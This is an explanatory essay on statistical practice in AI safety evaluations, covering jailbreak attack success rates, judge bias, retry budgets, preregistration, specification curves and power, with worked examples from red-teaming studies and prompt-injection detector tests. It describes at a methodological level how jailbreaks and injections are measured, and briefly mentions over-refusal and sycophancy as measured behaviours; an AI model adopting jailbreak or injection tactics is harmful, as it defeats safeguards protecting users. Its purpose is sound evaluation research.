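# Statistical reporting in AI safety evaluations: confirmatory and exploratory results, power, multiple comparisons and attack success rates near zero

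## What an attack success rate measures and what a study infers from it

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon, but the training does not always work. A jailbreak is an attack that gets an answer where the developer intended a refusal, and red teaming is attacking a system to find such failures. To measure how robust a model is, researchers usually run many attacks and calculate the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that a judge scores as successful. The judge can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a second language model or a person.

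Researchers use these rates to rank models, rank attacks and decide whether a defence works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rates often fail to support such conclusions. Some of the problems are statistical (too few requests, too many comparisons, rates too close to zero), and others concern what the rate counts. These problems matter whenever researchers compare two rates, but not when they only want to show that a failure is possible, since one genuine success is enough.

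### From an attempt to a rate

Suppose researchers collect 100 harmful requests and attack two models, A and B, ten times with each request. They do this once with a defence switched off, such as a filter that screens incoming messages, and once with it on. This gives four conditions of 1,000 attempts each. The judge labels each response 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. A request is "broken" in a condition if at least one of its ten attempts in that condition is labelled 1.

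| Model | Defence | Successful attempts, of 1,000 | ASR by attempts | ASR by requests broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | 120 | 12% | 40% |
| A | on | 60 | 6% | 26% |
| B | off | 120 | 12% | 15% |
| B | on | 90 | 9% | 12% |

Without the defence, the two models look equally vulnerable by the share of attempts that succeed, but model A looks far worse by the share of requests with at least one success. Both measures are correct, because model A fails occasionally on many requests and model B fails nearly every time on a few. A reader who has only one of the two rates cannot work out the other. For example, 120 successes could come from as few as 12 requests or from all 100.

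The second rate rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts although the attack has not improved. In the invented evaluation, if every request had the same 12% chance per attempt, ten attempts would break about 72 requests out of 100. The actual figures are 40 and 15 because requests differ widely in difficulty.

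The best rate to use depends on the question. An attacker who can retry freely cares whether any attempt eventually succeeds, while a developer who wants to know how many harmful answers a given volume of attack traffic will produce needs the rate per attempt. Published studies use both, and several others. Chouldechova and colleagues found the label "Top-1" used for at least two different quantities. In one usage, a request counts as a success if any variant of the attack works on it. In the other, researchers compute an ASR for each variant over all requests and report the highest. *The Great Pretender* (2026), by contrast, uses a criterion that grows stricter as the number of repeated evaluations rises, so the ASR can drop sharply between one repeat and ten.

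The choice of judge can affect the ASR more than any of this. Nguyen and colleagues tested one family of attacks on three models with 50 requests each, and they report that all the judges scored the same responses. A keyword rule, which counts any response free of listed refusal phrases as a success, gave an ASR of 96.0% (144 of 150). A language model instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7% (4 of 150). When the researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only restated the request in English. Which judge is stricter can also depend on the attack. A third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, counted 94 successes for the same family, compared with the language model's 4, but none for another attack, for which the language model counted 56.

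### What the requests are a sample of

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. For model A without the defence, it might be the probability that, in up to ten attempts with this method at these settings, a harmful request of this kind draws at least one response that truly breaks the developer's rules. The 40% in the table is an estimate of that probability. To specify the estimand, researchers must decide what counts as success, which population of requests the study covers, and under what conditions and with what resources the attack runs. Chouldechova and colleagues call these three decisions together a probabilistic threat model.

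The population is the least obvious of these. Current discussion of it in AI largely began with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which proposed that researchers treat evaluations as experiments and analyse them as other sciences do. Its central assumption is that the questions in an evaluation are a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. Researchers can then use the score to estimate how the model would do on questions outside the evaluation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, has since added regression models that estimate the difficulty of each question. The software library *evalci* (2026) packages the standard methods, all of which are decades old. Adoption is still uneven, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a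 survey of the proposals.

A researcher can also do without Miller's assumption and make a claim about the 100 requests alone. The uncertainty is then smaller, because it comes only from the randomness in the model's responses and not from the choice of requests. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of its publication, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of requests "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first and not on the second. Researchers who study attacks nearly always want to measure the second, since hardly anyone cares how a model handles 100 particular requests.

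However, researchers do not draw harmful requests at random from a population. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that the usual sets contain 100 to 500 prompts, that researchers often cut these down to 40, 50 or 100, and that many papers document the selection poorly or not at all. The prompts are mostly short, English and repetitive in form. The statistics below therefore account only for the sampling error in drawing these 100 requests from a population that resembles them. The difference between that population and what real attackers ask for could easily be larger than the sampling error.

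### Sampling error and the logic of a test

Another 100 requests from the same population would have given a somewhat different ASR. Sampling error is the gap between the observed rate and the true one that results from which requests were sampled, and the standard error is its typical size. For a share p of n independent requests, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here n is 100, not 1,000, because the ten attempts on each request have similar outcomes and so are not ten independent pieces of evidence. For model A without the defence, the standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60/100), or 4.9 percentage points.

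A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from about 30% to 50%. The 95% means that if many teams each drew 100 fresh requests and built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This method is unreliable for rates near zero, which need other intervals. Samples of the usual size leave considerable uncertainty about the true rate. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts are compatible with true rates from 41.7% to 58.3%.

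For model A, the defence lowers the ASR by requests from 40% to 26%, a drop of 14 points. Since both conditions use the same requests, the researchers can compare them request by request. Suppose the attack succeeds on 22 requests in both conditions, on 56 in neither, on 18 only with the defence off and on 4 only with it on. (The last group can occur because responses are random, so an attack may succeed on a request in one round and fail in the next.) The standard error of the difference is then 4.5 points, and the interval runs from about 5 to 23. If the researchers had treated the two conditions as unrelated samples, the standard error would have been 6.6 points and the interval 1 to 27. Miller recommends the paired calculation wherever two models have answered the same questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language account of his paper, calls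 the gain in precision "free" and reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular evaluations.

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, which here is that the defence has no effect. Twenty-two requests came out differently in the two conditions. If the defence has no effect, each of them was equally likely to differ in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, which was 18 to 4. A split that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4 times in 1,000, so p = 0.004. By convention, researchers call an effect statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the defence has no effect, which also depends on what proportion of similar defences have no effect.

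A test can produce a false positive, which declares an effect where none exists, or a false negative, which misses a real effect. The 0.05 threshold limits false positives to at most about 5% of tests of useless defences. Model B's results show how easily a false negative can happen. Its ASR by requests went from 15% to 12%. Suppose the attack succeeded on 5 requests only with the defence off and on 2 only with it on. Seven fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so the researchers cannot reject the null hypothesis. But they have not shown that the defence fails on model B either. The interval runs from 2 points worse to 8 points better, and an improvement of 8 points would cut the rate by about half.

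### When two rates can be compared at all

This arithmetic assumes that the judge's labels are correct and that both rates estimate the same kind of quantity. Suppose one attack has an ASR of 0.65 and another has an ASR of 0.40. The first attack has the higher observed rate, but the claim that it is better concerns quantities beyond the data. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for the comparison to bear on that claim. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two estimands makes sense. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures its estimand. They illustrate a failure of conceptual coherence with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. No one would accept such a trial, however many patients it enrolled.

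They found a comparison of roughly this form in a well-known jailbreaking paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an ASR of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an older one on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. For the new attack, Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses per request and gave the judge only the one that a scoring model rated highest. For the older attack, they generated a single final response. If an attack succeeds on a given request in 1% of responses, the probability of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%.

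To see how much the counting rule contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the new attack on 100 requests, with 49 responses at each of its settings. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose markedly as the settings became more random. More random settings gave many requests a small chance of success where they had had almost none, and over 49 tries many of these requests succeeded at least once. The researchers also put 160 plain requests, with no attack, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 attacks reached 88%, also with about 50 tries per request, while the no-attack baseline was 31% with one try per request. The two studies did not use identical judges, so, as the researchers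 point out, the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable.

Real attackers can retry, so an attack that allows 392 tries with little effort may well be the better one in practice. Because that claim depends on the effort each attack takes, testing it requires giving both the same budget, as Beyer and colleagues also ask. Budgets can decide which attack ranks higher. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on one model, an attack allowed up to 25 responses per request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for an attack allowed one. When both were allowed at most five, the first attack's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. This was one run on 50 requests, and changing the budget also altered how the first attack searches, so little can be concluded from how much the results changed. The reversal is still a good reason to distrust any ranking that does not state its budgets.

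Validity can fail even when budgets match, sometimes because of the requests and, probably more often, because of the judge. The same study of 17 attacks had a category of ten "harmful" political requests, with answers that supposedly violated OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the requests against the policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. The judge matters because a study's expected ASR is the judge's true positive rate times the true success rate, plus its false positive rate times the true failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed on exactly half of requests for each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, the judge correctly flags 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives an expected ASR of 0.46. On the second,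 those rates are 90% and 30%, and the expected ASR is 0.60.

Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges over about 5.3 million responses and found biases of up to 24% between models and up to 25% for particular attacks. Multiple attempts per request worsen the problem, because the judge can err on each one. If a judge has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, it would report about 10 of 100 requests as broken after ten attempts at each, even if the model never failed.

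Standard errors and p-values account for sampling error. A larger sample reduces that error but does not correct a mismatch of estimands or a biased judge, and it can make the wrong answer look certain. For example, if a study tests the two equally unsafe models with expected ASRs of 0.46 and 0.60 on separate samples of 100 requests and observes exactly those rates, the difference is just significant (p = 0.045). With 10,000 requests each and the same observed rates, the models are still equally unsafe, but the difference is 20 standard errors and the p-value is effectively zero.

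## Confirmatory and exploratory analyses

The p-value of 0.004 for model A's defence is valid only if the researchers would have run the same test, with the same judge and the same 100 requests, whatever the responses had been. If they chose any of these after looking at the results, the 0.05 threshold no longer keeps false positives to 5%, and readers can't detect the problem from the calculation alone.

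A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that researchers fixed, along with the outcome measure and method, before the data could influence their choices. An exploratory analysis is one that they chose, or could still have changed, after seeing the data. It suggests hypotheses but does not test them. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction between prediction and "postdiction", which is explaining what one has already observed. Researchers usually show that an analysis is confirmatory by preregistering it, which means making a dated, unalterable record of the planned analysis before they collect data.

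A result's value does not depend only on whether it is confirmatory or exploratory. A researcher who reads through the responses and notices that a defence fails whenever requests arrive in Portuguese may have made the most useful discovery of the study. But a p-value computed on those same requests cannot test the idea, because the researcher would not have had it if those requests had not supported it. A confirmatory test can also be worthless if the judge scores responses badly.

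### How choices multiply the routes to a significant result

Anyone who analyses an attack study has to choose a judge, a set of requests, a rule for responses that the judge cannot read, a set of models and a test. Three judges, four sets of requests, two rules, three sets of models and two tests make 144 possible analyses, and a researcher could defend most of them. Even a minor choice can change the result substantially. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), counting the last answer when a model marked several in one response raised Llama 4's accuracy on a bias benchmark from 76.7% to 93.0%.

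In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect to measure how much flexibility in data collection and analysis raises the false positive rate. They let the researcher use four common practices: choosing between two related outcome measures, adding participants after a non-significant result, including or omitting a control variable, and dropping one of the conditions. Each practice alone raised the false positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

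*The Garden of Forking Paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why running only one test does not prevent inflated false-positive rates if the results influenced the choice of test. Suppose an evaluation has 800 requests in eight equal categories, and the defence is useless. The researchers see that the defence seems to work best on fraud, recall that its developers trained it on examples of fraud, and test only that category. If the results had favoured malware, they would have recalled a reason to test that category instead. When the category is chosen in advance, a two-sided test at the 5% level has about a 2.5% chance of making a useless defence look significantly helpful, and the same chance of making it look significantly harmful. When researchers pick the most favourable of the eight categories after seeing the results, the chance that the defence looks significantly helpful rises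 to 1 − 0.975^8, or about 18%.

That is the same error rate as running all eight tests and reporting the best. But the paper reports only one test, so readers can't tell how many to correct for. The researchers may not realize that a correction is needed either, since each step seemed reasonable when they took it.

Researchers often go on to present a hypothesis they took from the data as though they had held it all along. Kerr (1998) called this *HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A reader then mistakes the fraud result for a successful prediction, although the data would have appeared to confirm any hypothesis drawn from them.

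### Cases that are hard to label

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) involves several of these cases. Tava trained one language model to attack another and studied why the attacks grow more alike during training. The experiment had three arms: one in which the defending model also kept learning, one in which it stayed frozen, and one in which it kept learning while the attacker learned at half the usual rate. The outcome was a ratio that equals 1 when the attacks are as varied as an untrained attacker's and falls as they become more alike.

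Before the first iteration, Tava recorded the arms, the settings and two primary measurements in version control, which keeps a dated history of changes to files. An analysis is confirmatory if the researcher followed a plan that the data did not influence, and registration is only evidence of this. A private plan that the researcher really followed therefore does make the analysis confirmatory, but readers have to take the researcher's word for it, because the owner of a private repository can usually rewrite its history and nobody else knows whether it once held other plans.

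Public registration is also weaker evidence in AI safety than in medicine that a plan preceded the results. A clinical trial takes months and leaves records, but a team can run an entire AI evaluation in an afternoon and register the plan the next morning. A plan is more convincing if it was registered before the model it covers was released.

Tava's planned analysis covered 12 iterations. At that point the ratio was 0.496 with the frozen defender and 0.891 with the learning one, a difference of −0.395 (95% interval −0.520 to −0.270). Tava then extended the run to 24 iterations with this result already known, and the difference shrank to −0.033 (−0.088 to 0.020). Extending a run after seeing the data can produce false positives. If a researcher tests at the halfway point and tests again at the end when the first result is not significant, the false positive rate rises from the nominal 5%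 to about 8%. Tava avoided this problem by reporting the iteration 12 result as planned and labelling everything later as exploratory.

The later result is still more informative. With the extension, it looks as though freezing the defender mostly made the attacker's range of attacks narrow sooner, whereas a reader of the planned result alone would conclude that freezing leaves the attacker with a much narrower range. The planned result is also limited by the small number of runs. Each arm ran once, and the arms with the frozen and the learning defender had identical settings for the first two iterations, because the first defender update came after the second. Yet by iteration 2 the ratio was already 1.074 with the frozen defender and 0.915 with the learning one, and the intervals did not overlap. The intervals reflect variation between requests but not between runs, so part of the planned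 difference could be luck.

A subgroup analysis can be both planned and exploratory. Suppose researchers plan to analyze twelve categories of request but make no predictions about any of them. Although they fix the categories in advance, they still use the data to decide which result goes in the abstract. For a subgroup analysis to be confirmatory, the plan has to include the prediction, the test and the method for controlling false positives across the subgroups.

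Researchers can also plan a test on data they already have. Tava reanalyzed three earlier runs and found that successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general after each of the 72 training updates. Tava labels this result exploratory too, and notes that 72 comparisons from three runs are far from 72 independent confirmations. A plan for old data can still be confirmatory if nobody has yet looked at the relevant outcomes, though it is hard to prove to anyone else that nobody has.

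A paper can contain both confirmatory and exploratory results, so the label applies to each claim rather than to the whole paper. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors that screen text for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material an application reads. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless inputs in one dataset, then applied the thresholds unchanged to four other collections, where the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks. These miss rates are a fair test of the thresholds because the four collections played no part in setting them. The 1% false alarm rate on the first dataset is not a finding, because Biswas chose the thresholds to produce it. On harmless inputs from the other collections, the detectors flagged between 1.3% and 46%, partly because one collection was designed to provoke false alarms.

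Biswas also excluded some categories of attack, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to treat them as harmless, and gave empirical support for this choice. The reason is sensible, and the exclusion probably lowers the reported miss rates, which works against the paper's thesis. But if Biswas used the data to help decide what counts as an attack, the miss rates do not have the same protection as the threshold.

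### A registered study and its deviations

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and *Safety Under Scaffolding* is a good example of it in practice. The study measures the share of safe or correct benchmark answers rather than an attack success rate, but attack studies involve the same kinds of choices.

Gringras tested whether models are as safe inside a scaffold as when called directly. A scaffold is software that calls a model, often several times, and turns its outputs into one answer. The study used three. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's draft. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers them separately and merges the answers. Gringras ran six models with direct calls and with each scaffold on benchmarks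 of social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), correct refusal (XSTest with OR-Bench) and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Before collecting data, Gringras registered four hypotheses on the Open Science Framework, a public registry: that scaffolds change the share of safe answers, that the change differs between models, that it differs between benchmarks, and that it grows with the scaffold's complexity.

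The paper has four parts with different histories:

| Part | Records | Registration | Status of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scaffold study | 60,112 | Registered; sycophancy benchmark added by addendum | Confirmatory for the four hypotheses, with deviations |
| Factual-recall control | 12,000 | Registered as a sycophancy test, which it turned out not to be | Comparison task with no safety content |
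| Phase 2, on the wording of review instructions | 14,400 | Registered separately | Descriptive |
| Format experiment | 4,400 | Design frozen before collection | "Pre-data exploratory" |

In the main study, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered it by 0.8 points. Both of these drops were statistically significant (p = 0.017 for each) but within the margin Gringras had registered as negligible.

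Gringras logs nine deviations from the plan and marks four of them as resolved because the final version follows the plan. In one of these four, an earlier version of the paper scored refusals with a keyword rule, although the plan specified a language model as judge. The two methods agreed poorly (kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In one exploratory analysis of DeepSeek's answers, the keyword rule gave a fall of 14.2 points and the judge gave a rise of 3.6. Because the registered plan specified the judge, Gringras had a reason to prefer it that did not depend on which result looked better.

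The changed estimator is harder to assess. The plan called for a mixed model, which gives each question its own level of difficulty. Gringras instead used a logistic regression without that feature and adjusted the standard errors for the similarity of answers to the same question. This is a respectable method, but Gringras did not fit the planned model to the same data, so nobody can compare the two. The effect of map-reduce, with a p-value below 10^−56, would almost certainly remain significant under the planned model, but a result with a p-value of 0.017 might not.

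Gringras also added a sixth model, Mistral Large 2, after registering the plan but before unblinding the results. Since the results could not have influenced this choice, it does not inflate the false positive rate. It does change the estimand, which matters for the small effects. Averaging the changes Gringras reports for each model gives −0.8 points for both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold over all six models, but −0.3 and −0.2 over the five registered models. For map-reduce, the average is −7.0 over six models and −7.2 over five. In Gringras's own checks, neither small effect is significant without Claude Opus 4.6, while the effect of map-reduce still is.

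The remaining deviations are a response-length limit that a configuration error set too low, fewer alternative analyses than planned, and a choice the plan left open. Gringras had collected questions with both short and long contexts, and the plan did not specify which were primary. The paper uses the short ones. A vague plan gives little protection, because the researcher is free to decide anything it does not specify.

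The addendum affects whether one of the paper's results counts as confirmatory. Gringras found that the registered "sycophancy" questions were actually about facts, such as how language models work, and replaced them after collecting some early data. Of four registered predictions about particular benchmarks, the paper reports only one as confirmed, that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy. The measured reduction was 2.1 points (p = 0.009), but it comes from the replacement questions, so it is confirmatory only if Gringras chose those questions and their scoring rules before seeing how models answered them.

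Phase 2 had its own registration, which specified a sample of questions that did not overlap with the main study, but all 600 questions came from the main study. Gringras also kept records that the protocol would have excluded and did not run the registered tests, and therefore calls the results descriptive. Even without these deviations, the predictions would be less impressive because small pilot experiments had already suggested the hypotheses.

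Reusing questions is a problem because any quirk of the sample can affect the results again. Repeating a test on the same questions can show that an effect is stable, but not that it holds for similar questions. In Phase 2, instructions to check aggressively for bias lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. That result is worth taking seriously, and worth repeating on new questions. The paper's overview labels Phase 2 "pre-registered", and a reader who saw only that label would trust the result more than Gringras does.

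### One experiment under two labels

Map-reduce often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the model worked on them. Gringras therefore suspected that question format mattered more than the scaffold, and ran a further experiment. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, each directly and through a simplified scaffold, for a total of 4,400 records.

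Gringras first described this work in an early 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The post calls the format experiment "separately pre-registered" and confirmatory, and says that it included 18 falsification tests, none of which failed. The October 2026 paper calls the same experiment "pre-data exploratory". It describes the 18 tests as checks, gives no overall count of passes for the open-ended results, and states that the decision rules for several of the tests have not been shown to be preregistered. For one audit, the records contain no independent, dated evidence that the criteria predate the samples.

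The second label is better supported. The idea came from earlier data, as most hypotheses do, and an experiment on new data can still test it if the researcher fixes the prediction and the criteria first. Gringras could not document that these conditions were all met. Freezing the design limits what the data can influence, but the researcher can still decide how to interpret the results after seeing them.

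Several figures changed as well:

| | Post, early 2026 | Paper, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the main analysis | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Non-sycophantic answers, direct calls | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| Safe answers on BBQ, multiple choice | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| Gap between open-ended and multiple choice on BBQ | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Over-refusal with the multi-agent scaffold | Decreased | 32.0% against 30.9%, not significant |
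| Variation in outcomes explained by choice of benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Reliability of a combined safety score (0 to 1) | 0.000 (interval 0 to 0.752) | 0.251 (interval 0 to 0.879) |

The sycophancy figure rose because Gringras discovered that the 2,000 sycophancy records for Gemini 3 Pro had come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removed them. This one exclusion was clearly justified, but it moved a headline figure by 4.6 points. It also affected the post's claim that no combined safety score "achieves non-zero measurement reliability". The paper confirms that the reliability estimate is still zero without the exclusions. With them, the estimate is 0.251, and the interval is so wide that the data are consistent with both a useless score and a very good one.

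The change on BBQ weakens the format finding the most. The open-ended score is 99.2% in both versions, so only the multiple-choice score changed, which reduced the gap from 16 points to under 5. The effect of map-reduce (7.3 points) and the format gap on sycophancy (19.6 points) are the same in both versions. None of this suggests bad faith, and Gringras published both sets of numbers. But readers who know only the post have seen a confirmatory label and several figures that Gringras has since withdrawn.

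### Specification curves

When several analyses are defensible, researchers can estimate the effect under each specification, meaning each complete set of analysis choices. They plot the estimates from smallest to largest, with the choices marked underneath, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on particular choices. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) set out the method in *Specification Curve Analysis*.

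Gringras's primary specification curve varies which benchmarks to include (three options), which models to include (three options), and whether to count an unreadable answer as unsafe or exclude it (two options). In all 18 resulting specifications, map-reduce significantly lowers the odds of a safe answer, with odds ratios between 0.51 and 0.73 (1 means no effect). A second curve, which Gringras labels exploratory, varies nine choices and has 384 specifications, of which 256 include map-reduce. The odds ratio is below 1 in 249 of those 256, and the decline is significant in 233.

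The curves show that the smaller effects can change direction depending on the specification. In the main analysis, the multi-agent scaffold slightly reduces safety, but in the exploratory curve it significantly improves safety in 74.2% of the specifications. A researcher who reported a single specification could have published either result. ReAct's effect is significant in 12 of the 18 primary specifications, but in at least two of those 12 it is an improvement, so a count of significant results can include effects in opposite directions.

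A specification curve covers only the choices its author thought to vary. Gringras's plan listed 29 kinds of choice and between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications, far more than the two curves contain. The curves also depend on how the results are analysed. When Gringras corrected the standard errors for repeated use of the same questions, 13 of the 54 results in the primary curve became significant.

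Agreement across specifications also does not rule out an error that they all share. In a side test of commercial software for building agents, a faulty rule for reading answers created a 48-point gap between two products. The specification curve did not reveal the error. Gringras found it by reading the raw responses next to their scores.

### A trial with a null primary result

The distinction between confirmatory and exploratory results matters most when other people summarise a study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without help from language models. The primary outcome was completing all the core laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the group with language models did, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet.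 Given the size of the trial, these percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, and the difference is far from statistically significant.

After seeing the data, the researchers pooled results across tasks and estimated that help from a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a reduction by a quarter and more than a doubling. They also labelled their subgroup analyses exploratory.

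A fair summary of the trial would begin with the primary result, describe it as inconclusive, and present the post-hoc estimate of 1.4 as a hypothesis for a larger trial. With nine successes in total, the primary result is compatible with a substantial benefit or a substantial disadvantage from AI. It would be wrong to report that the trial proved AI gives novices no help. It would be just as wrong to report that AI makes novices 40% more successful in the laboratory, because this turns the post-hoc estimate into the main result and omits both its interval and the fact that it concerns single tasks, not the complete set. People who write such summaries often have a view about how dangerous the models are, and they can find a number here to support it whichever side they take.

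### Objections, and the case for a fresh sample

Red-teamers cannot specify an attack before searching for it, because a skilled attacker adapts to each refusal. No one needs to register this search, which can show that a failure is possible. Researchers who also want to say how often the attack works, or that it works better than another, can fix the attack after the search and test it on requests that were not used to develop it.

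Suppose a team tests 20 attacks on 100 requests each, with independent results, and every attack has a true per-request ASR of 20%. The standard error of each measured rate is 4 points, and the highest of 20 such rates is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate. The attack that scores highest can therefore be expected to show an ASR of about 27% or 28%. If the team then tests that attack on 100 new requests, its expected ASR is 20%. Testing every attack on 200 requests from the start would only reduce the exaggeration to about 5 points.

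The second sample can confirm the result only if the team fixes the attack, the judge, the number of attempts, the exclusions and the test before running it. The requests must be new draws from the same population, because new responses to the old requests would rule out only chance variation in the model's output. If the attack adapts to each response, the team can instead fix the search procedure by specifying who or what searches, the budget, when the search stops and what counts as a success.

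Another objection is that preregistration does not make a hypothesis good, and two examples from Gringras's study support it. The registered sycophancy questions did not measure sycophancy. The fourth hypothesis, that safety falls as scaffolds become more complex, easily passed its registered test for a trend (z = −14.88). Yet the shares of safe answers, in order of complexity, were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, which Gringras points out is a single drop at the last scaffold rather than a gradual decline. Preregistration addresses one source of error, the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. It does not protect against a bad measure or a test that fits the question poorly.

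Companies withdraw models, sometimes within months, which can prevent a later team from replicating a result independently. The original team can still collect a confirmatory sample by running the fixed attack on the fresh requests in the same week, while the model is available. For choices that concern only the analysis, such as which judge to use, the team can collect all the responses at once and leave half of them unopened until it has registered its plan. If the original model is gone, a test on its successor is still worthwhile, although it answers the broader question of whether the finding extends to newer models.

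Splitting the sample reduces precision. If a team has 200 requests and keeps half of them for confirmation, the standard error for an attack success rate of 20% is 4.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the full set. A team that uses most of its requests to find an effect may have too few left to confirm it.

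## Statistical power for the design that was run

In the invented evaluation, model B's ASR by requests was 15% without the defence and 12% with it, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.45). How much this counts against the defence depends on how likely the study was to detect a defence that works. Suppose the defence halves the true ASR from 15% to 7.5%. Suppose also that the attack succeeds only without the defence on 10% of requests, and only with the defence on 2.5%. With 100 requests and the same test, researchers would get a significant result about 48% of the time.

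Power is the probability that a given design and test will detect an effect of a stated size. Here it is 48%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. Both depend on the test, the baseline rate and the way the data are grouped, as well as on sample size, so "200 prompts give adequate power" has no definite meaning until the researchers specify the rest.

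### Sample size for two rates

When two conditions use separate samples of independent requests, the number of requests needed in each is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates the researchers want to distinguish. The false positive rate is α, with a z-value of 1.96 for a two-sided test at 0.05. The probability of missing the effect is β, with a z-value of 0.84 for 80% power (β = 0.20). The square of the sum of these z-values is about 7.85. The square brackets contain the variance of a single outcome in each condition. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the required sample. Going from 80% to 90% power takes about a third more requests, which may be worthwhile if missing an effect would mean deploying a less safe model.

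Gringras planned the scaffolding study with a calculation of this kind. The paper reports 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 percentage points for one model, one scaffold and one benchmark, assuming 500 cases per group and 90% safe answers at baseline. The formula above gives 5.9. But the baseline on the sycophancy benchmark turned out to be 33.8%. With the same number of cases and the same power, the formula gives a smallest detectable change of 8.1 points for a fall and 8.6 for a rise. A common shortcut, which uses the baseline variance for both groups, gives 8.4 in either direction.

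The detectable difference grows as the rate approaches 50% because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), is largest there. A reader who applied the published 5.8 points to the sycophancy results would therefore overestimate the design's sensitivity. No single figure fits every model, because the share of non-sycophantic answers ranged from 11% to 49%. Closer to zero, the detectable difference shrinks in points but becomes large relative to the rate, a problem that a later section covers.

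### Using the same requests in both conditions

Both figures assume that each condition has its own questions. In fact, Gringras gave every scaffold the same questions, so the relevant variance is that of the difference on a single question. To calculate it, subtract 2r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) from the square brackets, where r is the correlation between the two outcomes on the same question. The detectable differences for 500 questions then become:

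| Correlation r | Fall from 90% | Fall from 33.8% | Rise from 33.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gain from pairing) | 5.9 points | 8.1 points | 8.6 points |
| 0.5 | 4.1 points | 5.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.7 | 3.1 points | 4.5 points | 4.7 points |

In the invented evaluation, the correlation between model A's results with and without its defence was 0.54. The planning figure in the scaffolding study is thus pessimistic for a single model and benchmark, as Gringras points out, but working out by how much requires the correlation, which researchers can estimate from a pilot or from earlier data on similar models.

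The benefit of shared questions shows in the one directional prediction that Gringras confirmed, a 2.1-point reduction in sycophancy with the multi-agent scaffold. The comparison used about 2,480 answers per configuration, from five models. If these had been independent answers to different questions, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 3.8 points, and a difference of 2.1 points would have had a p-value of about 0.12. The actual analysis, which accounts for the shared questions, gave a p-value of 0.009.

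### Repeated attempts and the design effect

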